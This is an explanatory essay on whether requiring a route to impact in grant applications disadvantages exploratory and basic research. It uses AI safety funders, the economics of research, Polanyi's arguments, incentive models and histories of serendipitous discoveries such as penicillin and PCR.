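# Does demanding a route to impact penalize exploratory and basic research?

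## What funders ask for and what the objection says

A route to impact is a statement, written before a research project begins, of the steps by which the project would produce a practical benefit. Government agencies, charities and reviewers ask for one in many fields, and Britain's research councils required one from most applicants for about a decade under the name Pathways to Impact. In AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, people usually call it a theory of impact or a theory of change, and the intended benefit is a lower risk from AI. Critics think the practice deprives curiosity-driven research of funding, though the largest payoffs of such research often surprised even the researchers. Defenders think AI safety needs direction more than most fields because it is young and may have little time.

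### A questionnaire for safety papers

One unusually explicit version of the demand comes from two machine learning researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offered authors of AI safety papers a form of fifteen questions, the X-Risk Sheet. It concerns existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Seven questions call for a written answer and eight for a tick in a box. The main ones, in paraphrase:

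- How is the work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI?
- Which hazards or failures does it affect directly, and which contributing factors does it affect indirectly?
- In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life or, failing that, do a great deal of good?
- Do the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, or lack a demonstration on leading-edge models?
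- Does the approach cost so much in capability or money that competitors would drop it?
- How does it improve safety more than it improves AI capabilities in general, and how might it bring the danger closer?

The box about assumptions and leading-edge models matters most for early-stage work. Hendrycks and Mazeika justify it by arguing that deep learning has so many plausible ideas that an untested proposal has a fairly low expected value. They also caution that no single answer determines whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

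They also don't want all research to have to reduce risk directly, and earlier in the same work they call such a requirement simplistic. Failures in complex systems have many interacting causes, and a rule that accepts only direct links leaves out the remote ones, such as an organisation's attitude to safety or the price of adding a safety feature. This is why they ask about indirect effects. It is enough for an author to answer that the work improves monitoring tools or gives other researchers something to measure.

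Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five papers, including one on adversarial training, in which researchers train a neural network on inputs altered to fool it. They argue, roughly, that a powerful AI system with a flawed objective would search out the flaws, much as an attacker searches for inputs that fool a classifier, so methods that harden a network against attackers might one day harden objectives too. They concede that the paper's way of measuring small alterations may not carry over. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after the method had become a standard baseline. It is unclear whether the researchers who wrote the paper could have made the argument at the start, or whether a funder would have believed them.

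### What applicants had to write in 2026

Funders ask for a route to impact before the work is done. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, ran a 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI with grants from under $1 million to more than $5 million. Its reviewers considered whether a successful project would advance the science and whether there was a "plausible argument" that it would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced systems. It listed vague methods among the common reasons for weak proposals, with "we will explore" as its example. It also marked down applicants who did not explain what success would lead to and what they would learn from failure. Its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy, so the funder asks for direction even though it considers the science immature.

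The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, went further in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed in October 2026 and offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. One criterion was how much a project could reduce existential risk from AI within short timelines. Another gave priority to concrete milestones in the next one to three years. But Foresight also listed high-risk, high-reward potential, which favors projects that are less certain to succeed.

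Coefficient Giving (a large funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) tells founders applying to its Project Tailwind that they will need "a compelling theory of change". It also warns them that feedback will be scarce, that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions, and that avoided catastrophes are nearly impossible to measure. But Tailwind funds new organisations, and a founder asking for millions can fairly expect harder questions than a researcher asking for a year's salary.

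The fullest account of such a process comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which leads a funding coalition called the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the first round, in 2025, set five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, a capable team, and whether the proposal was "actionable". To meet the last, applicants had to outline pathways for impact, including how they would share the findings or how others would apply them. The first-stage form had no separate box for this, so applicants had to fit it in around a 500-word account of the problem and another 500 words on deliverables.

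*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, helped those applicants sharpen their theory of change, and funded 60. About seven in eight applicants were therefore eliminated before the institute offered that help. Abstract work can evidently pass, since the funded projects include some that are a long way from any product. Two economists and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, and two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The institute didn't break down the rejections by criterion, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants failed for lack of a route to impact.

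Some demands are milder. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research described two scenarios that worried the funder, listed 21 research areas, and said the funder "may" ask applicants to connect their proposals to those worries. Applicants began with a 300-word note. That call has closed, and Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding*, its list of open programmes in late 2026, includes no successor, though the organisation finds most of its grantees through its own searches. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund after more than 820 grants and has launched a Transformative AI Fund, which promises early funding that is "tolerant of failure". Its staff expect a meaningful share of their best grants to go to projects they would not have known to request.

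### Which research the demand touches

Basic research aims at understanding, without a particular use in mind. Exploratory research is work whose question or method is still open and may change with what the researcher finds. It can also have a practical goal, so it need not be basic. For example, a team may know that it wants to catch AI systems that deceive their users but not yet know which method will work. Targeted research is work that a funder commissions or selects because it addresses a named problem. "Targeted" describes the funder's reason for paying, so a researcher can do targeted work simply out of curiosity.

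In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes argued against the common picture of basic and applied research as two ends of a line, on which a step towards use is a step away from understanding. He replaced the line with a grid that classifies research by whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought to understand the structure of the atom without a use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted a commercial system of electric lighting and had little patience for the physics behind it. Louis Pasteur had both aims. He studied fermentation partly to help manufacturers whose product kept spoiling, and in the process he helped to found microbiology.

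Pasteur's work shows that a search for understanding can have a use in view from the start. Research can also become useful when the researcher intended no use, because usefulness depends on what other people do afterwards. For example, engineers later built lasers on the physics Bohr began.

On a funding application, a researcher in Pasteur's position can write an honest route to impact, whereas one in Bohr's has to invent one, borrow one from a colleague, or leave the box blank. Suppose a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has noticed that small language models trained from different random starting points often end up with similar internal structures. She wants eighteen months to find out which structures recur and in what order they form, and to pursue whatever she finds. Her project is basic and exploratory. A colleague who ran the same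 experiments to learn when a model acquires a harmful goal would be in Pasteur's position, and would find the application form much easier to fill in.

### Four strengths of demand

How difficult the form is for her depends on how much the funder demands. The calls above mix their demands, but it helps to distinguish four levels of strength.

| Demand | What the applicant must do | Closest example |
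|---|---|---|
| Name the problem | State which known problem the work bears on | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
| Sketch a route | Give one plausible way the work could help | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
| Defend a route | Argue for particular steps against objections | Coefficient Giving, 2026 |
| Compete on the route | Accept a score for how much the route promises | Foresight Institute, 2026 |

The researcher can name a problem in one sentence. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list even had a heading that covered how a model's internal structure develops during training, so she can cite that heading without changing her plans.

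A researcher studying how structures form during training can sketch a route to impact in an afternoon. She could write that if structures form in a regular order, developers might one day inspect a half-trained model for early signs of a harmful goal. That sentence is true, and "might" marks it as uncertain. To satisfy Schmidt Sciences, she would also have to replace "explore" with a list of experiments and comparisons, and say what she would learn if nothing recurred. She can do both, and doing so probably improves the proposal. On an X-Risk Sheet, she would have to tick the box for results not shown on leading-edge models, and perhaps the one for work that advances safety by advancing the study of AI in general, but neither tick would rule out her proposal.

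She runs into trouble when she has to defend the route. She must explain why a pattern in small models should hold in large ones, which developer would run the inspection and whether it would stop a training run because of the result, and why a cheaper tool that watches only the model's outputs wouldn't do as well. She can't, because the answers depend on results she doesn't have. The sensible move is to narrow the project. She could drop the open survey and look for a single structure connected with deception. Or, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends, she could promise progress on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger safety goal. Either might be a good project, but both mean she gives up following whatever she finds.

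If reviewers score the route to impact, her proposal also has to compete with others on that score. Suppose another team proposes a monitor for AI agents that would be ready for testing in a year. Its route is short and has dated milestones. Her route has more uncertain steps, and she cannot give a date for the last one, so she will probably rank lower however good her science is, unless the reviewers give real weight to high-risk work. That ranking could be right, since the monitor may be the better use of the money.

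### The objection and the reply

Applicants have complained about this publicly. In the 2023 forum post *grant applications and grand narratives*, one describes applying to three funders in this area. Two asked in identical words what impact the project would have on the world and what the path to impact was; the third asked for a plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The applicant wanted to do narrow projects, such as testing vegans in the effective altruism community for nutritional problems, and when asked about impact felt an urge "to make things up", and then to quit. In an application for money to review the literature on stimulants, they began adding a grand expansion they didn't want to carry out, but removed it before submitting. However, another of their applications succeeded with little more than the claim that the project would improve the community's reasoning, which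 they attribute partly to knowing the judges.

In a comment below the post, a former grantmaker at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures agreed, and added that the highest impact sometimes comes from people who weren't thinking about impact and stumbled on something like penicillin. Braun (2026) makes the related complaint in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding in AI safety are "biased against research ambition". Ambition is slightly different, since an ambitious project can have a definite route to impact but only a small chance of completing it.

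Put together, the objection comes to four claims:

1. Large payoffs often come from research with no stated use.
2. Nobody can foresee those payoffs when the researcher applies for money.
3. A demand for routes to impact therefore rejects such research or distorts it.
4. The loss exceeds what the demand saves.

A critic needs all four claims to be true, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next. Penicillin is relevant to the first, but one success cannot establish "often" without some count of the undirected projects that led nowhere. The second could be false even where the first is true, because a good panel might see promise that the researcher had not thought to describe. The third depends heavily on how much the funder demands. The imaginary project could meet a demand for naming or sketching without changing. The applicant's story supports the part about distortion, but it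 is only one person's experience, and in the stimulant case the applicant caught the distortion in time.

The policy depends on the fourth claim, which critics argue for least. Money and people that go to one project are unavailable to another. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this point in reply to Braun. He was glad that some ambitious theoretical work had gone ahead, but he judged that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the inner mechanisms of neural networks, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have been doing instead. He offered no measurement, but the critics have not measured the loss on their side either.

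Defenders of the demand reply that a field with few researchers and no settled methods can drift for years on interesting questions, and that asking for a route to impact is an easy way to notice this drift. They add that if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, a discovery that takes thirty years to prove useful will come too late.

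## How a test of predicted impact can select against exploration

Critics claim that demanding a route to impact causes exploratory work to be rejected or distorted. Most of the theory behind that claim comes from economics and began as an argument about companies. Around 1960, two economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, concluded that profit-seeking firms would not pay for enough basic research.

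### Gains that are hard to foresee and hard to keep

Richard Nelson argued in a 1959 article, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, that firms fund too little basic research because society gains more from it than they do. Basic research often proves useful, but not necessarily in an industry where the firm that paid for it does business. A company with one product gains little from a discovery that helps ten other industries, so Nelson expected basic research mainly from firms with many product lines. Many firms also dislike the risk and the long wait before a discovery earns money.

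Nelson's discussion of goals bears more directly on application forms. He placed research on a spectrum from applied to basic. Applied projects have tightly constrained goals, but towards the basic end, where uncertainty is high, a sensible researcher keeps the goals loose and changes them as results come in, because loose goals then return more per dollar. His example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. After they recovered, he injected them with a fresh culture that should have killed them. When they stayed healthy, Pasteur shifted his research to finding out why.

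Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) makes the general argument that research produces information, and nobody can fully predict what information a given effort will yield. The producer struggles to keep the gains, since anyone who uses the information partly reveals it. Once the information exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so charging any price excludes people who could have benefited. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. Arrow suggested that a buyer might instead rely on the average value of similar information in the past.

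Arrow thought these problems were worst for basic research, whose results feed into further research and not directly into products. He wrote that their value for further research is "much more conjectural" than their value in production, and therefore more likely to be underestimated. This doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, because people can also overestimate a conjectural value, as they do in waves of scientific hype. It does follow if buyers count only the uses they can name, and a reviewer who scores routes to impact may well do this.

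Only part of the argument about firms applies to funders. A government agency or a charity doesn't need to keep the gains from research, so the difficulty of keeping them is a reason for such funders to exist, as Arrow concluded. It isn't a reason for them to stop asking applicants about impact. But the uncertainty of research is a problem for funders too. A funder with a single purpose also resembles Nelson's firm with a single product, because a charity that pays only for lower risk from AI has no reason to count a result that turns out to matter in medicine. It can reasonably leave medicine to other funders, but if every funder counts only the results that serve its own purpose, some valuable projects will have no funder.

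Nearly fifty years later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his article but corrected one assumption. He had partly believed that basic researchers work with little interest in practical applications, but his own study of the transistor changed his mind. He now thought that most modern science belongs to fields defined by their practical purpose, such as cancer research or computer science. In two surveys, industrial research executives mostly named such fields when asked which academic fields had helped them most. Many basic researchers therefore have a use in mind, as Pasteur did, and the objection applies fully only to the rest.

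### Who knows enough to choose

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected to central direction on different grounds. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to a team trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of those pieces will fit together. The team does best if everyone works in sight of the others, so that whenever one helper fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. If a supervisor gave all the orders, the team could act only on what one person can see. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results, and that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill.

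A demand for a route to impact is much milder than central direction, since the researcher still proposes the question. But Polanyi's account of scientific judgement suggests another way the demand could go wrong. He observed that each scientist can judge only a small part of science, including the fields next to their own, and that these overlapping areas of competence maintain common standards from astronomy to medicine. A panel can rely on this overlap when it assesses scientific merit, but to assess impact it has to follow a chain of steps through engineering, business and perhaps politics, and it may have no member who knows those fields.

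Polanyi's evidence is weaker than his theory. In January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity when asked on a BBC discussion programme. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, and Polanyi counted it as an application of Einstein's equation relating mass and energy. But the physicists then building the bomb in secret could have answered the question, so foresight depends partly on whom the funder asks. Polanyi's remark about Einstein is stronger evidence. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when he started, because a dozen or more major discoveries still had to come before anyone could build one.

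Polanyi also described a 1945 attempt to balance British science. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, received a memorandum requesting a list of subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent out seven main recommendations, which as far as he could tell had almost no effect. He thought this showed that no central authority could do better than scientists following their own judgement. But it was one weak committee exercise, and the committees were looking for gaps between subjects, not judging the likely benefits of projects.

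Polanyi thought scientific opinion should guide grants to the most promising scientists and subjects, though he accepted that it would sometimes suppress original work. He excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and he allowed for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years think they are in such an emergency. His jigsaw analogy also depends on everyone wanting the whole picture. A funder who urgently needs one corner would move helpers there, even if the rest of the puzzle took longer.

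### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how an honest reviewer can rank two projects in the wrong order. A directed project has a definite route to a practical result, while an exploratory project has a small chance of a very large payoff. The reviewer can name every benefit of the directed project but only a tenth of those the exploratory one might bring.

| | Directed | Exploratory |
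|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it succeeds | 10 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| True average value | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewer's score | 3 | 0.4 |
| Average total from 20 grants | 60 | 80 |
| Chance that 20 grants yield nothing | under 0.1% | 82% |

The reviewer rejects the better project because she can foresee a larger share of the directed project's benefits than of the exploratory project's. She would have to foresee more than three-quarters of the exploratory project's possible benefits to score it above the directed one. If she missed nine-tenths of the benefits of both, she would score the directed project 0.3 and the exploratory one 0.4, and choose correctly.

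Directed work has unforeseen benefits too. In OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts how Karl Jansky, whose job was to deal with static on an overseas radiotelephone service, traced some of it to the stars and so began radio astronomy. Critics therefore need to show that reviewers miss a larger share of the benefits of exploratory work than of directed work. That is plausible, since a directed project's main benefit is usually the one named in the application, but it doesn't follow just because benefits are unpredictable.

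Suppose the reviewer sees her mistake and funds twenty exploratory projects. Together they are worth 80 on average, compared with 60 for twenty directed projects, but there is an 82% chance that they produce nothing. A single success would bring 400, twice what the directed projects would bring if all twenty succeeded. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a funder would need to pay for 230 exploratory projects. A national research council could do that, but a small charity probably couldn't. Arrow likewise observed that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer.

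If the exploratory project's true chance of success is instead 0.005, its average value falls to 2 and the directed project is better, so the reviewer makes the right decision for a bad reason. The two projects have the same average value when that chance is 0.0075. No one can tell a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200 by reading a proposal. A long record would hardly help either, because 200 grants would all fail 13% of the time if the chance were 1 in 100 and 37% of the time if it were 1 in 200.

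### How much weight a forecast deserves

A reviewer who knew that she always named a tenth of the benefits could multiply her exploratory scores by ten. Random error is harder to correct, because she doesn't know which scores are too high and which too low. Statisticians have a standard formula for how far to trust a forecast of this kind:

weight = var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

"Value" is the true worth of each project in a pool, and "error" is the difference between the forecast and that worth. "Var" is variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The formula assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true values. The best estimate of a project's value is then the pool's average plus the weight times the difference between the forecast and that average. When true values and errors have the same spread,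 the weight is 0.5. When the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the true values, their variance is nine times as large, so the weight is 0.1.

Suppose the projects in a pool are worth 4 on average, and a reviewer forecasts that one proposal will be worth 14. If the forecast deserves a weight of 0.5, the best estimate of the proposal's value is 9. If it deserves a weight of 0.1, the best estimate is 5, and a proposal with a forecast of zero would still have an estimated value of 3.6. If forecasts of exploratory work are this poor, most of the difference between a favorable review and an unfavorable one is noise.

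The same formula can also favour directed work, because a funder gains by picking the best proposals and can pick better where forecasts are better. Suppose directed projects are worth 3 on average and exploratory ones 4, and true values in both pools follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the right weight to give forecasts is 0.5 for directed projects and 0.1 for exploratory ones. If the funder pays for the top-scoring tenth of each pool, its directed projects will be worth about 5.5 on average and its exploratory ones about 5.1. So a funder who makes no systematic mistake could still prefer directed work, even though the average exploratory project is better. If the standard deviation for exploratory projects is 3 instead, the funded ones will be worth about 5.7 on average, more than the directed ones. Measuring the real size of reviewers' errors requires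 testing their forecasts against results.

### Rewarding people for trying the unknown

The form also affects how people work once they have the money. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a person who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The person can use a known method, which succeeds with known probability p, or try a new method whose probability of success is unknown. The new method's expected chance of success on the first try is e, which is below p, but one success would raise it to q, which is above p.

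To explore, the worker tries the new method, keeps it if it succeeds and goes back to the known method if it fails. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, exploring pays when

e ≥ p − p(q − p) / (1 + q − p)

The fraction on the right is how much the worker should be willing to give up in the first period for information. For example, if p is 0.5 and q is 0.7, exploring is worthwhile when e is at least about 0.42. A new method with a 0.45 chance of success in the first period does slightly worse in that period, but averages 1.04 successes over both periods instead of 1.00. The gain grows if there are more periods, or if colleagues can copy a method that works.

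Manso then added an employer who sees the results but not the method, and who worries that the worker will do nothing. If the employer pays for success in the first period, the worker will choose the known method, which is more likely to succeed early. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success. It rewards two successes in a row, or a success that follows a failure. When the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the employer may even do best to pay for early failure, because it is then stronger evidence that the worker tried something new. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. But the contract never pays for failure in the second period, since this would only reward idleness.

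A funder rewards early success if it sets milestones for the first year and renews only the grants that meet them. Researchers who want a renewal will then choose methods that are likely to work within that year. The Foresight Institute's preference for concrete milestones within one to three years could have this effect, depending on what happens to those who miss them. Manso also found that a series of short contracts works as well as a long one for getting people to repeat a known method, but always works worse for getting them to explore, and sometimes can't get them to explore at all. Exploration also depends on timely feedback, so Schmidt Sciences' question about what applicants would learn from failure fits Manso's model well.

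Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could fine-tune the previous manager's choices or try something different, such as a new location. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all profits, and some a share of only the later profits, so that early failure didn't reduce their pay. The last group innovated more and performed better. In a plain-language summary, *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso lists academic tenure among the real arrangements that protect people from the consequences of early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found a similar pattern among life scientists.

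However, Manso's contract is a way for an employer to encourage exploration, whether or not exploration is worthwhile. If the new method is hopeless, the same contract encourages work that will fail. The model also concerns what a funder rewards after the work begins, whereas applicants write a route to impact beforehand. A funder could ask for a route and still not penalize a researcher whose route fails.

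### Unpredictable does not mean valuable

None of these arguments shows that exploratory research is worth more on average than directed research. An unpredictable payoff can still be a poor one on average, as it is with lottery tickets. In the worked example, exploration came out ahead because its average value was assumed to be 4, a number that does not come from the theory.

Nelson's 1959 article offered an indirect reason to think the average return on basic research is high. Some firms pay for basic research even though they keep only part of the gains. If that part covers the cost, the total gains must exceed the cost, and society should want more research of the same kind. But firms presumably choose the projects whose benefits they can best foresee and keep, so those projects are a poor guide to the ones no firm would fund. Nelson admitted that the argument wasn't conclusive, because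 basic research is not a uniform commodity.

Looking back in 2006, Nelson thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too much like ordinary risk, where people at least know the odds. In many real cases nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took, let alone given it a probability. No one could then estimate the probability that the worked example sets at 0.01, or even say whether it is above or below 0.0075. Critics therefore can't claim that payoffs nobody can imagine have a high expected value, nor can defenders claim that they have a low one.

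Even a funder who was sure that exploration is worthwhile on average would have to choose among exploratory proposals. Suppose it has money for twenty projects and receives two hundred proposals. Every applicant, including those with hopeless ideas, can truthfully write that the work's greatest benefits may be unforeseeable. Rosenberg makes the same complaint about public budgets in OpenMind, where he writes that the likelihood of unexpected benefits "hardly constitutes a guide" to how much to spend or on which fields. A funder could go by scientific merit, as Polanyi wanted, or by the applicant's record, but these are forecasts too. They may be better forecasts than a guess about distant uses, but it would take evidence to show that.

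Arrow proposed dealing with the problem in stages. Little is known early on about which lines of research are best, so a funder should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) advised the US Air Force that backing several approaches at once makes most sense when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the full system. A research funder could apply this advice by making many small first grants and a few large later ones. The Air Force knew what it wanted to build, though, and was uncertain only about the method. So a funder can ask applicants to name the problem they are working on, the weakest of the demands described earlier, and still support a wide variety of approaches.

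### A simulation that favours spreading the money

Some people go further and say that if nobody can pick winners, funders should spread the money evenly or draw lots. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, built a computer simulation that seems to support this. It contains 1,000 people whose talent is scored from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital, which stands for success. For 40 simulated years, 500 events move around at random, half of them lucky and half unlucky. An unlucky event halves the capital of anyone it touches, while a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

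In one typical run, the most successful person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented, at 0.89, finished with less than one. Over 100 runs, people with a talent above 0.8 were the most successful 3% of the time, slightly more than their share of the population, which is about 2%. The most talented person in each run finished with about 63 units on average, compared with 33 for people of middling talent.

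The researchers then added a funder who gives out money every five years. They judged each funding rule by the share of talented people (those with talent above 0.7) who finished with more than their initial 10 units. Each rule had the same total budget, and the results were as follows:

| Share of people funded | Chosen at random | Chosen by past success |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 97% | 61% |
| A quarter | 88% | 45% |
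| A tenth | 67% | 35% |

Equal grants for everyone did best, at 98%, compared with 30% with no funding. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that rewarding past success is naive and that equal or random funding would help talented people more.

Most of this comes from how the model is set up, because the grants themselves count towards success. With the equal split, everyone receives 10 units every five years, as much as they started with, so nearly all of them should finish above 10. In the typical run, about 16% of people met no events, so without funding they would finish with exactly 10 units and not count as successful. One extra unit makes them count as successful although they have done nothing. This could explain about 16 of the 37 percentage points gained in another version, where everyone received one unit every five years.

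The measure is also biased against funding successful people. Most of them have already passed 10 units, so giving them more money can hardly raise the number who pass. But it should raise total capital at least as much as giving the money out at random. In the model, a unit of capital grows according to its owner's talent and luck, no matter how much the owner already has, and successful people are slightly more talented on average.

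The importance of luck is largely an assumption too. Ten lucky events multiply capital by 1,024 if the person profits from all of them, while going from average to outstanding talent only raises the chance of profiting from each event from about 0.6 to about 0.8. Real research careers may be like that, but the simulation can't show that they are. The model also has nothing equivalent to a research proposal. Nobody in it chooses between a safe project and an exploratory one, and the funder never reads a forecast of impact. The simulation can illustrate the danger of treating past success as proof of talent, but it provides no evidence about whether asking for a route to impact makes funders choose worse projects.

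## What the histories of discoveries show

Critics of impact statements usually begin with a story, such as how Alexander Fleming noticed mould on a dish and found penicillin, or how two radio astronomers heard a hiss they couldn't get rid of and found the afterglow of the Big Bang. These stories bear on the first two claims of the objection, that large payoffs often come from research with no stated use and that nobody can foresee them. Such luck is commonly called serendipity, which here means a valuable finding that the researcher wasn't seeking or that came about in an unplanned way.

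### Four kinds of lucky finding

That definition covers quite different events. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted them by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and whether the finding solved that problem or a different one. The four resulting types are named after Horace Walpole, who coined "serendipity" in 1754; the sociologist Robert Merton; the American science administrator Vannevar Bush; and the economist Paula Stephan.

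| Type | Researcher's aim | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | A defined problem | That problem, by an unexpected way | After ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | A defined problem | A different problem | Pfizer tested a drug for angina and found that it treated erectile dysfunction (Viagra) |
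| Bushian | No particular problem | An existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands (saccharin) |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask, and a film inside held the broken pieces together (safety glass) |

A demand for a route to impact would have affected these discoverers differently. Goodyear could have named the right benefit and been wrong only about the steps, and Pfizer could have written a good route to a heart drug. Both could have met the demand, but they would have run into trouble later if a funder had insisted on the original plan. Fahlberg and Benedictus would have had trouble meeting the demand at the start. Yaqub concludes that serendipity doesn't automatically support basic research. If lucky findings are just as common among people working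 on a defined problem, the case for basic research looks somewhat weaker.

How a discovery is classified can depend on the period a historian looks at. Someone who saw only the moment at the stove would think Goodyear had no problem in mind. Roy Plunkett found Teflon while looking for a refrigerant. It was at first too expensive to be useful, so a historian who stopped after the first year would record it as a curiosity. The builders of the atomic bomb then used it for gaskets that had to resist a corrosive gas, and decades later it was used in frying pans and pacemakers.

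Yaqub also describes four mechanisms, and thinks each is necessary to some degree but none is likely to be enough alone. A finding can be theory-led, because an odd result stands out only against an expectation. It can be observer-led. Many scientists had operated on African frogs before Michael Zasloff noticed that their skin contained a substance that kills microbes. It can be error-borne, as it was when Barry Marshall tried to grow bacteria from patients with stomach inflammation. His laboratory threw out culture plates after 48 hours if nothing had grown, but over one Easter weekend somebody left the plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria appeared. A finding can also be network-emergent, when other people supply the skill or explanation that the finder lacks.

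Marshall knew what he was looking for but still needed the mistake to find it. A funder who wants lucky findings should therefore worry about what happens after the award, including whether researchers have time to follow up an odd result. This may matter more than the wording of the application.

### Penicillin

Fleming was studying staphylococci, a common group of disease-causing bacteria, at St Mary's Hospital in London in 1928 when a mould contaminated one of his plates and killed the bacteria around it. In an honest impact statement for that work, he might have written that describing the varieties of staphylococcus would help doctors recognise infections, but he couldn't have mentioned antibiotics. A reviewer would probably have given the statement a low score.

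A statement covering Fleming's whole career would have come closer. He had worked on infected wounds during the First World War, and in the 1920s a drop from his runny nose fell on a plate and dissolved some of the bacteria. According to Yaqub, discovering the substance responsible, lysozyme, made Fleming alert to anything else that might do the same. So he could have named the right problem, killing bacteria in the body, but no steps towards solving it.

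Alexander Fleming suggested in 1929 that penicillin might serve as an antiseptic, but he couldn't purify it. About ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on it at Oxford, and in 1940 they showed that it protected infected mice. Their grant applications mentioned possible medical use, which they could do honestly because they had Fleming's result. Florey later said that the team had studied penicillin out of scientific interest, not concern for patients, so the route to impact in an application may be a poor guide to why someone wants to do the work.

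Merck and Pfizer then helped turn penicillin into a drug that factories could produce in bulk. Even this directed stage needed luck, because the high-yielding strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe that Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, noticed in a fruit market. But most of the effort came after people knew what they wanted, and without that effort Fleming's observation would not have led to a drug.

### The cosmic microwave background

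Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In 1964, while preparing to measure radio waves from the Milky Way with an antenna built for satellite communication, they found a faint hiss that came equally from every direction. They suspected the equipment and cleaned pigeon droppings out of the antenna, but the hiss remained. They understood it only after contacting physicists at Princeton, who recognised it as radiation left over from the hot early universe.

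Penzias and Wilson could have written a respectable impact statement, because a company that sends signals by satellite wants to know how much noise comes from the sky and how much from its own receiver. But their discovery had no practical benefit at the time, and it still has none comparable to penicillin's. It was valuable because people learned from it how the universe began. Even with perfect foresight, a funder who counted only practical benefits would have given it almost no credit.

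The discovery of the cosmic microwave background is also a weaker example of an unforeseeable discovery than it first appears, because George Gamow and his colleagues had predicted such radiation in the 1940s. Yaqub calls the discovery serendipitous only because Penzias and Wilson didn't know about the prediction. The Princeton group was already building an instrument to look for the radiation, and made its own measurement within about a year. The accident determined who found the radiation first and brought the discovery forward a little. Much of what cosmologists now know from the radiation comes from later satellites designed to map it.

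### Bacteria from hot springs

The case that best fits the critics' argument began in Yellowstone National Park. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock wanted to know how organisms live in very hot water. In 1966 he and a student, Hudson Freeze, went to a hot spring and collected a bacterium that grows best at about 70°C. They named it *Thermus aquaticus* and put it in a public culture collection. In 1976 researchers in Cincinnati purified the enzyme that copies its DNA.

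In 1983 Kary Mullis, at the biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA. A technician heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that short primers attach and an enzyme can build a new partner for each strand. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Cetus's first enzyme broke down in the heat, so someone had to add more in every cycle. The enzyme from *Thermus aquaticus* survived the heat, which let a machine run the whole process unattended.

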